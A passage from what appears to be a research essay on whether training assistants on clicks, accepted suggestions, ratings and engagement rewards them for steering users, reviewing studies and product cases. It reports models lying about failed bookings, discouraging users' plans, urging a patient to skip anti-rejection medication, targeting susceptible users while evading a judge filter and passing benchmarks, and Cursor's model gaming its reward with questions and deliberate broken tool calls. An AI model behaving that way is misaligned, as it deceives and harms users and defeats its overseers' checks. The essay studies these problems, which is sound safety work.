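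Myopic training, which optimizes only for immediate reward, does not protect against steering when a model is rewarded for clicks on its suggested questions. A click changes the user's request and earns the reward in a single step, so the objective rewards influence by design. This is harmless as long as the questions people are most likely to click are also the ones that serve them best.

Developers do not rely on the click-based score alone. ByteDance combined it with fixed rules and other quality measures. *Generative Query Suggestion via Intent Coverage and Query-Level Credit Assignment* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives exact weights for a system at Alibaba's Qwen unit. A suggested question scores 0.6 if a judge model finds that it meets every quality criterion, plus 0.4 times its predicted chance of a click. A question that fails any criterion can score at most 0.4, which is less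 than any question that passes. Among questions that pass, however, only the predicted chance of a click affects this part of the score. A separate reward encourages each list of suggestions to cover different things the user might want, which makes it harder for the model to fill the list with variations on the most clickable question.

### When one acceptance makes the next more likely

Accepting suggestions can become a habit, so the chance of acceptance may not stay fixed, as assumed so far. For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed people who had just written a short essay with an AI autocomplete tool. One participant read each suggestion in full until about the fourth sentence, then "started hitting tab when the suggestion appeared without reading the entire sentence".

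Whether training rewards a model for building this habit depends on how much of the later reward is credited to each suggestion. Suppose that 20 more suggestions will follow in a session, and that each acceptance raises the user's chance of accepting each later one by 5 percentage points. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, that increase is worth 0.05 per later suggestion, or 1 in total, ignoring the further effects that the later acceptances have on each other. With one-step credit, a suggestion with chance p of being accepted still earns p − 0.25 on average, because the training procedure gives it no credit for the habit, even though the habit forms anyway. With whole-session credit, the suggestion also earns the extra 1 if it is accepted, which raises its average reward to 2p − 0.25.

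Rejections may also reduce trust. If each rejection lowers the later chances by 5 points, the value under whole-session credit becomes p − 0.25 + p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1.25.

| Expected reward for showing a suggestion | Valuable edit (p = 0.4) | Trivial edit (p = 0.8) | Chance of acceptance above which showing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step credit | 0.15 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Whole-session credit, acceptances build a habit | 0.55 | 1.35 | 12.5% |
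| Whole-session credit, rejections also weaken it | −0.05 | 1.15 | 41.7% |

When only acceptances have a lasting effect, rewarding the model for the whole session leads it to show suggestions that programmers would mostly reject. When rejections also have a lasting effect, the model scores better by withholding the valuable edit, because a likely rejection would lower its later score too much. This penalty shrinks as the session runs out, and once fewer than 15 suggestions remain, the model scores better by showing the edit. A model that had learned this pattern would start with safe, agreeable suggestions and leave the more demanding ones until late in the session.

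Public systems mostly seem to reward a suggestion only for what follows shortly after it. Alibaba's reward credits each suggested question with the scores of later questions, but only those in the same list, and the click measure covers a single turn of the conversation. Cursor's actual reward may reach a little further because of how it treats jumps to other places in the code.

### How selection can reward influence that training ignores

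Crediting a model only for short-term results doesn't fully prevent steering, because developers also choose between models. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study the possible effects of that choice in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, as when a news service makes its readers' clicks easier to predict.

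Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not pick up the behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. A myopic learner can have a hidden incentive to influence people, and a seemingly innocent change to the training set-up can reveal it.

Their simplest test for this uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect, but has the agent play against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating. Cooperating adds a full point to the next round, however, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A learner credited only with the current round's points should defect. Cooperation counts as failing the test because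 it shows that something in training has rewarded the learner for giving up points now to gain more later.

Learners trained with a one-step policy gradient, the same family of methods that Cursor uses, almost always passed. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still updated itself for immediate reward only, but those that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the outer loop copied them. Many populations ended up cooperating, especially when they were large and the copying was frequent.

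Some populations failed even when copying took place after every round, which leaves no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between rounds. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the learners are compared. Q-learning, one of the two procedures compared in the previous section, failed in the same way without any outer loop, and continued to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

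AI companies also run an outer loop when they choose which trained model to release. GitHub releases a new model only if it does significantly better in live tests, on measures that include the acceptance rate. Liu and colleagues tested five versions of the Alibaba system for a week, keeping each user on the same version. A version that made its users more willing to click would have scored better in this test, even though its training reward covered only one turn. The published results don't indicate that this happened. Choosing once among five versions is also much weaker selection than repeated copying in a large population. Selection would be stronger if a company tested hundreds of versions and built each generation from the best performers in the last.

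As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment during training. A learner that changes its environment for later benefit then leaves that benefit to the next learner, and gains no advantage when the learners are compared. For a suggestion model, this would mean rotating users among the candidate versions, so that users who had become accustomed to pressing Tab with one version would move on to another.

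In the prisoner's dilemma, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels, though ten learners with copying after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping failed in a simulated news service whose readers became more interested in whatever topic it put at the top. Population-based training made the service's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, with or without swapping. The drift in interests was built into the simulation, so the result is evidence that population-based training can enlarge such a drift, not that real readers drift as much. It increased the drift only for learners with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that a system has to predict fairly well before selection can have this effect.

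### Rewards for proposing tasks

A completion reward is high when the assistant finishes a task, or when a judge considers it finished. In the previous section, an assistant could raise this kind of score only by talking the shop owner into an easier request. An assistant that proposes tasks can raise it by proposing easy ones.

Suppose users send an assistant 100 requests in a week and it completes 60. It also proposes 100 small chores, such as renaming files or tidying a calendar. The users approve them all, and it completes 95. Its completion rate rises from 60% to 77.5%, though it is no better at anything people asked for. If the score is the number of completed tasks instead, the score rises from 60 to 155, and the assistant could raise it further by splitting each job into five steps for separate approval. A penalty for rejected proposals, like Cursor's for rejected edits, would not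 remove the incentive, because people readily approve small chores. The incentive disappears if somebody other than the assistant sets the tasks that count.

Recent research on training proactive agents mostly meets that condition. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), the reward is the sum of scores for task completion, proactivity and personalisation. The agent works with a simulated user whose request may be vague or precise. A check determines whether the agent has completed the task behind that request, so it cannot earn the task score by substituting an easier task.

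*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) trains agents, without a reward model, to ask customers for information that a task needs but the customer never mentioned. The benchmark records what each task requires, so the researchers can measure a question's usefulness without a judge model. In simulated retail conversations, the trained agents asked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer questions, and more of their questions led to the records they needed. In airline conversations, task success rose by 6 to 7 percentage points. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) also avoids using acceptance as a signal, by inferring the reward from what human experts did in logged conversations.

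These designs, like the scripted users in the previous section, leave an agent little to gain by changing what its user wants. They are therefore poor evidence about an assistant that chooses its own proposals for real people.

Models learn to make more suggestions when training rewards suggestions more highly. *ProactiveBench* (2026) tested this with models that interpret images, which could either name what a picture showed or make a suggestion when they were unsure. When a suggestion was rewarded less than a correct answer, the trained models generally balanced the two well. When both were rewarded equally, a small model called Qwen2.5-VL-3B made too many suggestions, rarely gave a correct answer and became less accurate. The experiment didn't examine whether the suggestions changed what anyone wanted.

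In a study of real programmers, *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared a chat assistant that offers unrequested suggestions with an ordinary one. Programmers completed 12–18% more tasks with the proactive assistant. When it made suggestions more often, it still raised their productivity, but their preference for it fell by half. A reward based only on completed tasks would not have reflected that drop in preference.

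*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring trust and timing as well as capability, because even correct work takes time to review and can rest on a misreading of what the user needs. But in the paper's tests of 23 combinations of models and supporting software, judge models often confused trust with capability. A developer who added a trust score from such a judge might reward good task performance twice.

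### Experiments on what people write and believe

An incentive to influence users can shape a model only if its suggestions affect people. The newest large experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested whether autocomplete can change opinions. According to Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second group received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured the tests, and could press Tab to insert them. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing.

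People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words, but this finding is less certain than the overall result because people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the rest in other ways.

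The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who received suggestions again moved towards the model's, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced. The study did not follow participants long enough to show whether the change lasted.

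The experiments build on an earlier one with 1,506 participants, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). In that experiment, an assistant configured to argue for or against social media changed both what people wrote and the views they reported afterwards. Bhat and colleagues later analysed detailed logs from 1,291 of those writing sessions, along with 19 interviews of their own.

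In the logs, suggestions were associated with the writer's choice of topic, which is closer to the choice of a next request. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when only words that the writers typed themselves were counted. Part of this association may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what the writer had already typed. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant, and those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections.

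In the interviews, writers said they felt in control because they could always reject or change a suggestion. Yet one admitted that they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant. Another disliked the suggestions and wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestions set the subject even though a reward based on acceptance would have scored them as failures.

The form of a suggestion also matters. In *Proactive AI as a Catalyst for Creativity?*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 15 people outline stories while 15 others secretly played the part of the AI and sent them suggestions, with the option of using a language model to draft them. In one session the suggestions were sentences ready to insert, and in the other they were questions about where the plot might go. With the questions, writers reported more autonomy and ownership but also more mental effort, and they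 thought the AI had contributed less. Training on insertions would favour ready-made sentences, because writers don't insert questions into their stories even when the questions give them ideas.

All of these experiments concern how assistants influence people, not what assistants learn from accepted suggestions. The opinionated assistants took a side because their designers instructed them to. The participants were also writing essays and stories rather than instructions to an AI. The results still make it plausible that suggestions can change what people ask for, in which case rewarding accepted suggestions could reinforce that influence.

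### Does acceptance reveal what users want?

Someone who defends acceptance rewards can reply that this argument overstates the importance of a key press. On this view, users understand their own needs and can easily ignore a suggestion, so a model that learns what they accept is learning what they want.

There is evidence that training on what users accept can improve suggestions. When Liu and colleagues removed the click reward from their training, human judges comparing the suggestions side by side preferred the full version in a net 11% of cases. When they removed the quality criteria, the net preference for the full version was 9%. Predicted clicks therefore carried information about quality that the written criteria had missed. Programmers who use Cursor also now see fewer suggestions that they have to dismiss.

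But a user deciding whether to accept a suggestion weighs it against the effort of typing something else. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a study of an assistant for Adobe's business customers, found that 36% of users' next questions were unrelated to the conversation so far. Suggestions that continue the conversation could not have matched those questions. If a user clicks one anyway, the log records the click but not the question the user would otherwise have asked.

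*CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) calls clicks one of the most direct signals of preference, but also noisy and biased. ByteDance's researchers noticed that users tend to click whatever comes first in the list, so they trained the reward model only on cases where a user skipped an earlier suggestion and clicked a later one. They also observe that users often click a suggestion that is good enough but not the best. Their correction addresses the order of the list, but it can't identify a better question that the list left out.

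How much an acceptance reveals also depends on when it happens. A programmer who presses Tab in Cursor can see the whole edit first. Someone who clicks a suggested question has not yet seen the answer, so the click measures only how appealing the question looks. A delayed measure would be more informative, as GitHub found when it began to count the characters that stayed in the code. For a prompt suggestion, that might mean checking whether the user is still glad a week later to have asked. But the suggestion may have changed the user's views by then, and the example of Bob the conspiracy theorist showed the same problem with scoring people by their later opinions.

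## Have models trained on user feedback learned to steer their users?

Developers can train models on user reactions other than accepting a suggestion, including a thumbs up or down, thanks or annoyance, and whether the user returns the next day. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training on such reactions from simulated users.

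They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), learns from single replies marked good or bad. Many other methods need two replies to the same message and a judgment of which is better, which a thumbs up doesn't provide. The training ran in rounds:

1. The model holds many conversations with simulated users.
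2. A second language model, told to take the user's point of view, rates each reply from 1 to 10. The average rating becomes the conversation's score.
3. The best-scoring sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up, and the worst-scoring sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. KTO makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The next round uses the updated model.

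The rounds continue until the ratings stop improving. A company that repeatedly releases a model, collects ratings and retrains it would be running the same loop with real people.

The conversations took place in four settings. In one, users discussed problems such as addiction or anger with a chatbot therapist. In another, they asked political questions that hinted at their own views. The other two settings bear more directly on steering. In one, users asked an assistant to book something, and in the other, they asked whether to try something risky.

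Before training, the model behaved acceptably almost everywhere, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, and the behaviour became more extreme with further training. Williams and colleagues show the before-and-after rates only in graphs. They found the same pattern when they trained three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which has 27 billion adjustable numbers, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

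### Talking users out of a booking

In the booking setting, a user wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket. The assistant calls a booking tool that always returns an error. The user can't see the tool or the error. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant admitted that something had gone wrong.

When a booking failed, the trained model said it had succeeded, asked for more details as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the user should book at all. The error message included an instruction not to give false information, but the model still lied.

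The third behaviour is steering in the sense used here. As with the shop owner, steering benefits the assistant because it does better at some requests than at others. An assistant with a broken tool succeeds at 0% of bookings, so it is more likely to succeed at almost anything else the user might ask for.

Steering became the main strategy after the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove the harmful ones from the training data. The judge filtered out false booking confirmations, so the model learned to discourage bookings instead of lying about them. In one example, a user is considering a weekend pass to a film festival but wonders whether the subtitles will be tiring. The original model mentions a technical problem and offers to try again. The model trained without the judge invents a price and says that a pass is available. The model trained with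 the judge agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests watching a shorter film or a trailer before committing to a pass.

A friend might give the same advice, but the comparison between the three versions of the model marks it as steering. All three face the same user and the same error, and only the last responds by trying to weaken the user's wish to go. The researchers measured how often the assistant tried to discourage a booking, which doesn't show whether the simulated users then gave up their plans.

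In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares the problem to a game of whack-a-mole. The judge removed one way of earning a good rating from a failed booking, but training still rewarded good ratings, and the model found another way. The new one was harder to spot because a user who has been talked out of going may never learn that the tool was broken, while a user who has been lied to will find out at the restaurant.

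### Changing what users do

The advice setting does measure an effect on the user. The user writes that they are unsure whether to do something risky for the first time, such as gambling online or skipping a medicine. After the assistant replies, GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, estimates the probability that the user will go ahead, and the program uses that probability to draw the outcome at random. The user reports back, the assistant replies again, and the user rates both replies.

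The researchers arranged for the risky choice to turn out pleasantly, at least in the short run, and people give higher ratings when they have just enjoyed themselves. Every assistant reply in a top-scoring conversation becomes a positive example, so training rewards the first reply for helping to put the user in a good mood.

An example with invented ratings shows how this can reward bad advice. Suppose users rate a cautious first reply 7 and an encouraging one 6. They then go ahead 20% of the time after the cautious reply and 80% of the time after the encouraging one. Users who went ahead rate the second reply 9, and those who didn't rate it 7.

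- Cautious: (7 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 7) / 2 = 7.2
- Encouraging: (6 + 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 7) / 2 = 7.3

The encouraging reply wins, although the user liked it less at the time. With myopic training, the cautious reply would win.

The trained model greatly increased the share of users who took the risky step, partly by leaving out the drawbacks. In one conversation, a transplant patient asks whether it is safe to skip one dose of their anti-rejection drug. The model replies that one dose won't make a huge difference and that the patient should trust their gut. The patient skips the dose and reports feeling free, and the model replies with delight.

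This is the clearest case in the experiments of a model that learned to change what a person does next because a later score depended on it. It doesn't fully demonstrate steering as defined here, for two reasons. First, the model influenced an action in the user's life, whereas steering would influence the user's next instruction to the assistant. Second, some users may have liked the encouragement immediately, in which case myopic training would also have taught the model to give it. Training a copy of the model on the first rating alone would test whether the later score was necessary.

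Such habits can also carry over from one kind of task to another. The model trained only on the advice conversations lied consistently about bookings.

### Finding the users who can be swayed

So far every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth more highly than approval of a habit they want to break. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. One group rewarded validation even when it was harmful, and the other rewarded sensible advice. The assistant also saw notes on each user, like those that persistent memory supplies. The notes described users in the first group as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and users in the second as independent.

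Even when only 2% of users belonged to the susceptible group, the model learned to treat them harmfully while behaving normally with everyone else. In two test cases, the same restaurant owner admits to shouting at his staff and his wife and asks for help. The cases differ only in the character traits listed in the notes. When the notes describe him as open to feedback, the model praises his honesty and suggests looking for the causes of his anger, but when they describe him as considering the chatbot infallible, it tells him that his staff and family are at fault and should fear him more.

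The share of susceptible users made almost no difference to how badly the model treated them. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest that the absolute number of examples matters more than the percentage. They compare this to how a language model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training text. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, 2% is several million people.

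A model can learn to target susceptible users by a trait unrelated to gullibility. In a further experiment, these users differed from the rest only in preferring red to blue, and the model learned to target them even faster. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

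Half the users in these further experiments were susceptible, which matters when the clues are weak. Suppose a harmful reply raises a susceptible user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. The reply then raises the expected rating whenever the user is more likely than not to be susceptible. If half of all users are susceptible, any clue in that direction is enough, but if only 2% are, the clue has to be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. A plain note in the memory can be that informative, but a turn of phrase rarely is. The later conference version of the paper (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that whether training rewards targeting depends partly on how easily the model can identify susceptible users.

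### What the safeguards and tests missed

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into every round, using two public collections of example replies that show which answers are harmless. Even when this material made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The second remedy was the judge that removed harmful conversations. The team tried versions with a general instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and another that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These often helped, but none worked reliably. The forum post describes two separate failures.

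Although the judge caught most of the harmful conversations in the therapy and politics settings, the model still became harmful. The conversations that passed were mild, but among them slightly worse replies got slightly higher ratings, and the model extended that trend well beyond its training data. In the therapy setting, the judge was eventually rejecting almost every conversation the model produced. Training examples that are each acceptable can therefore still make a model harmful if the ratings consistently favour the less acceptable ones.

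The judge didn't recognise the problem with bookings and advice. It let the discouraging replies through even though it was shown the failed tool call and its instructions counted concealing an error from the user as deception. A judge that sees one conversation at a time has little evidence to work with, because any single remark about subtitles could be sincere.

Standard tests did no better. Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on three public benchmarks. The first checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The second checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The third counts toxic completions of unfinished sentences. A higher score is worse on all three.

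| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with added safety training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Risky advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

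The booking model has the same scores as the original, and the model that talks people into taking risks scores better than the original on every test. The model with added safety training also beats the original on every test and has the lowest scores of all for sycophancy in answers and for toxicity, though it treats its therapy users about as badly as before. A company that relied on these benchmarks would have released it with more confidence than the model it started from. The tests could not have triggered the targeted behaviour, because their questions include no notes about a gullible user. One reader of the forum post proposed adding such notes, and the researchers expected this to produce much worse scores.

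The researchers also had the models write out their reasoning before replying. A few of these notes contained open plans to exploit a weakness, but far more often they contained arguments that the harmful advice was good for the user. One model was told that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill a particular person. It wrote that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. The training had never involved written reasoning, so it had not directly rewarded these arguments. The prompt that produced them was extreme and repeatedly pressed the model to explain its motives, so the answers may reveal little about what caused the behaviour. But a developer who searched such notes for an admitted plan to manipulate users would usually not have found one.

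### How much simulated users can show

Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble. Their booking tools failed every time and risky choices reliably turned out well, which isn't the case in real life. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was itself a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its instructions determined what it would reward. The experiments therefore show that a common training method can produce steering and deception when they earn higher ratings, but not how often this happens in real products.

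The researchers reply that, given the 2% result, only a small minority of users has to resemble the simulated ones. They list ordinary reasons why some people would. People may like being agreed with, give ratings before the consequences appear, or not know what the assistant did out of sight. The last reason applies to everyone, because even a level-headed user can't mark down a hidden error. I therefore find the booking result easier to apply to real products than the therapy result.

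The experiments also provide little evidence about slow influence. Most conversations had one or two rated replies. When the team tried up to ten, training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful than with one or two. None of the experiments resembled a relationship of several months, in which an assistant might gain from shaping what its user asks for later.

The evidence from real people comes from paid evaluators rather than users. Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which evaluators rated answers to reading and programming questions. Training on such ratings made models better at convincing the evaluators that wrong answers were right. Evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model normally has no information about the person judging it. The study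 did not examine what anyone asked for afterwards.

In a related 2025 paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, sales rose 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose 14%. This supports the general finding that training on an audience's approval can reward deceiving it, though the same reservation applies because these audiences were also simulated.

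### Cursor Composer and the clarifying question

Evidence from products comes from real users, but the comparisons are much less controlled. The best-documented case is Cursor, whose Tab model learns from accepted edits. Composer, its larger programming model, takes written requests, reads files, runs commands and changes code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses to Composer into rewards and can release a retrained version about every five hours. The company trains on real use because simulated programming environments model users poorly, although they reproduce the computer well.

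Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. It could be penalized for a bad edit but not for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.

Questions are often the right response to a vague request, and Cursor wanted Composer to ask some. But the reward never penalized questions, however many Composer asked. Suppose, for illustration, that a good edit earns 1, a bad one −1, and a question 0. If Composer has a 40% chance of getting the edit right, editing averages −0.2, so asking a question is better. If the user's answer raises the chance to 70%, editing averages 0.4, and Composer makes the edit. If the answer raises it only to 45%, asking again still scores better than editing. Composer can keep asking this way because the scheme has no penalty for taking up the user's time.

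Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code. The rate was falling, and the company says it would have dropped steeply without intervention. The team changed the reward function and the rate stabilised. Cursor had already closed a cruder loophole. It used to discard training examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a bad score. Cursor now counts broken calls as negative examples.

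Composer's clarifying questions are a learned behaviour, found in a real product and traced to the model's reward. They also affect what the user types next, since a question calls for an answer, but that effect was a by-product. Composer gained by not editing, whatever the user replied. Cursor tracked the editing rate but did not report how people changed their requests after being questioned. If some of them gave up and asked for something simpler, Composer would have gained again from the change in their requests, which would count as steering.

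Cursor does report one measure of users' later messages. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product, real-time training of Composer 1.5 had these effects:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two results suggest that people were getting better work, but steering could also produce them. A programmer who has learned to ask only for what Composer does well will send fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and keep more of its edits. To distinguish between these explanations, Cursor would have to compare the difficulty of the tasks that the two groups requested.

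Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater danger in training on real use but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users have work to finish and will object, so each hack effectively becomes a bug report. This argument holds for a model that stops editing code, because programmers want the edits and notice when they are missing. It is less convincing when the influence leaves users content, since someone like the person who decided against the film festival would not have reported a bug.

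Cursor expects Composer to work for hours at a time between messages, so that users judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This makes it harder for the model to get good feedback by tricking them. But good feedback on the result also rewards everything the model did along the way, including any early remark that led the user to accept a smaller task. Cursor is also exploring versions tailored to particular organisations. A model trained on one group's reactions can learn what that group needs, but also what its members don't check.

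### Teasers at the end of ChatGPT's replies

On 16 March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's most-used model, to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". The release note gives three examples, including "You'll never believe…" and a promise to tell the user three things about a subject. In the note, OpenAI does not explain what caused the phrasing or link it to any part of training, such as a reward for longer conversations.

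OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the launch announcement of 3 March, compares how the new model and its predecessor answered a question about the most important signing of the baseball off-season. Both replies end with an offer to say more, so the habit predates the new model. The older model offers to discuss whether the deal helps competitive balance "or quietly undermines it". The newer one offers to explain why the off-season felt quieter than expected, and adds that this is an interesting signal about what comes next. OpenAI presented the newer reply as an improvement, for reasons unrelated to its ending.

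A teaser, unlike a plain offer of help, withholds information. When an assistant offers to turn an outline into a timetable, the user knows what they would get. A hint at a surprising reason makes the user ask what it is, even though the reply could have given the reason in a sentence. The follow-up is also easy, because the teaser prompts a question the model can already answer. Even scoring each reply separately might therefore favour teasers, if the easy follow-ups earn good ratings.

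Like the offer that ended ChatGPT's Singapore plan, the teasers could also have come from the training texts, the raters' preferences or a reward for longer conversations. According to the launch announcement, GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and flow. That could mean that ratings were used in training, or that employees read complaints and adjusted their instructions. The teasers are therefore evidence that the model prompted its users' next requests, but not that it learned to do so from a reward.

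OpenAI continued in the same direction. According to the release notes, GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default model on 5 May, asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* reports that the change applies to requests for casual advice. OpenAI has described how the replies changed but has given no figures on whether people then asked fewer questions or different ones. Those figures would help show whether the teasers had been creating requests or the model had mostly been guessing what users already wanted. In the second case, users would keep asking about the same subjects without the teasers.

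### Thumbs-up data and the April 2025 rollback

OpenAI did link one well-known change in ChatGPT's behaviour to a reward used in training. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the default model at the time, that made the model markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

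OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that users can favour more agreeable answers. It believes that the new reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. One of the other changes concerned memory, which OpenAI thinks made the problem worse in some cases.

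OpenAI's checks before release resembled those that failed in the experiments with simulated users. Its automated tests looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy, and it went ahead because the numbers were positive. Both the training and the release decision thus favoured the flattering version.

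In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, ratings drove the change in the models' behavior, but the ratings were simulated. OpenAI's ratings came from real people, but the company changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison with a model trained without those ratings. Together, the experiments and the OpenAI case make it likely that ratings contributed to the sycophancy, but they don't show how much.

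Neither OpenAI's explanation nor its tests covered what users asked for afterwards. A user whose impulsive plan is praised may well return for help carrying it out, in which case the flattery has changed the next request. Thumbs-up ratings would have rewarded the flattery either way, because users give them before making their next request. The evidence therefore documents sycophancy that a reward probably strengthened, but any resulting steering was not measured.

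### Training on reactions and return visits

Meta has published an experiment with a similar signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Eric Han, Jun Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a "Love" reaction. They then trained an assistant using this prediction combined with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In live A/B tests, Love reactions rose by 28%. The researchers also report reward hacking when they optimised for reactions, and conclude that developers need to balance the objectives carefully.

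The experiment shows that a company can train a model on real reactions and get more of them. The increase may come partly from better answers and partly from replies that invite affection. Like a thumbs rating, each reaction applies to a single reply, so training doesn't directly reward the model for anything the user asks later.

A reward for continued use does give such credit. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by Robert Irvine, Douglas Boubert and colleagues, describes how Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, used signals from users' conversations to train a reward model that predicts how engaging a reply will be. The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies to each message, and the app discarded those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, average conversations became up to 70% longer, and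 retention, the share of users who came back, rose by more than 30%.

Here the score depends directly on whether the user sends another message, which creates a clear incentive to influence the user, and the behaviour of real users did change in the rewarded direction. The reward was used only to choose among replies from an unchanged language model, so the chatbot became more engaging without the model learning anything, though this makes no difference to the user. The measures count messages and visits but not their content, so an entertaining chatbot would raise them just as a manipulative one would.

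Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai. They consider the published conversations consistent with what their own models learned, and think training for engagement could have been responsible. This is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence because there are only a handful of cases and companion apps also attract people who are lonely or in distress. A much better test would compare the same app with and without the engagement score, looking at what users said and asked for over several weeks.

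## What does memory add to an assistant's influence?

An assistant's influence can build up over several weeks only if something carries it from one conversation to the next. Users remember some of what the assistant told them, and persistent memory lets the assistant keep a record too. This record adds to the assistant's influence in three ways. It puts the assistant's own wording into later prompts, so the assistant writes part of its future instructions. It provides cues for telling users apart. And a small bias in what the assistant records can repeat over many sessions.

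### Notes that become instructions

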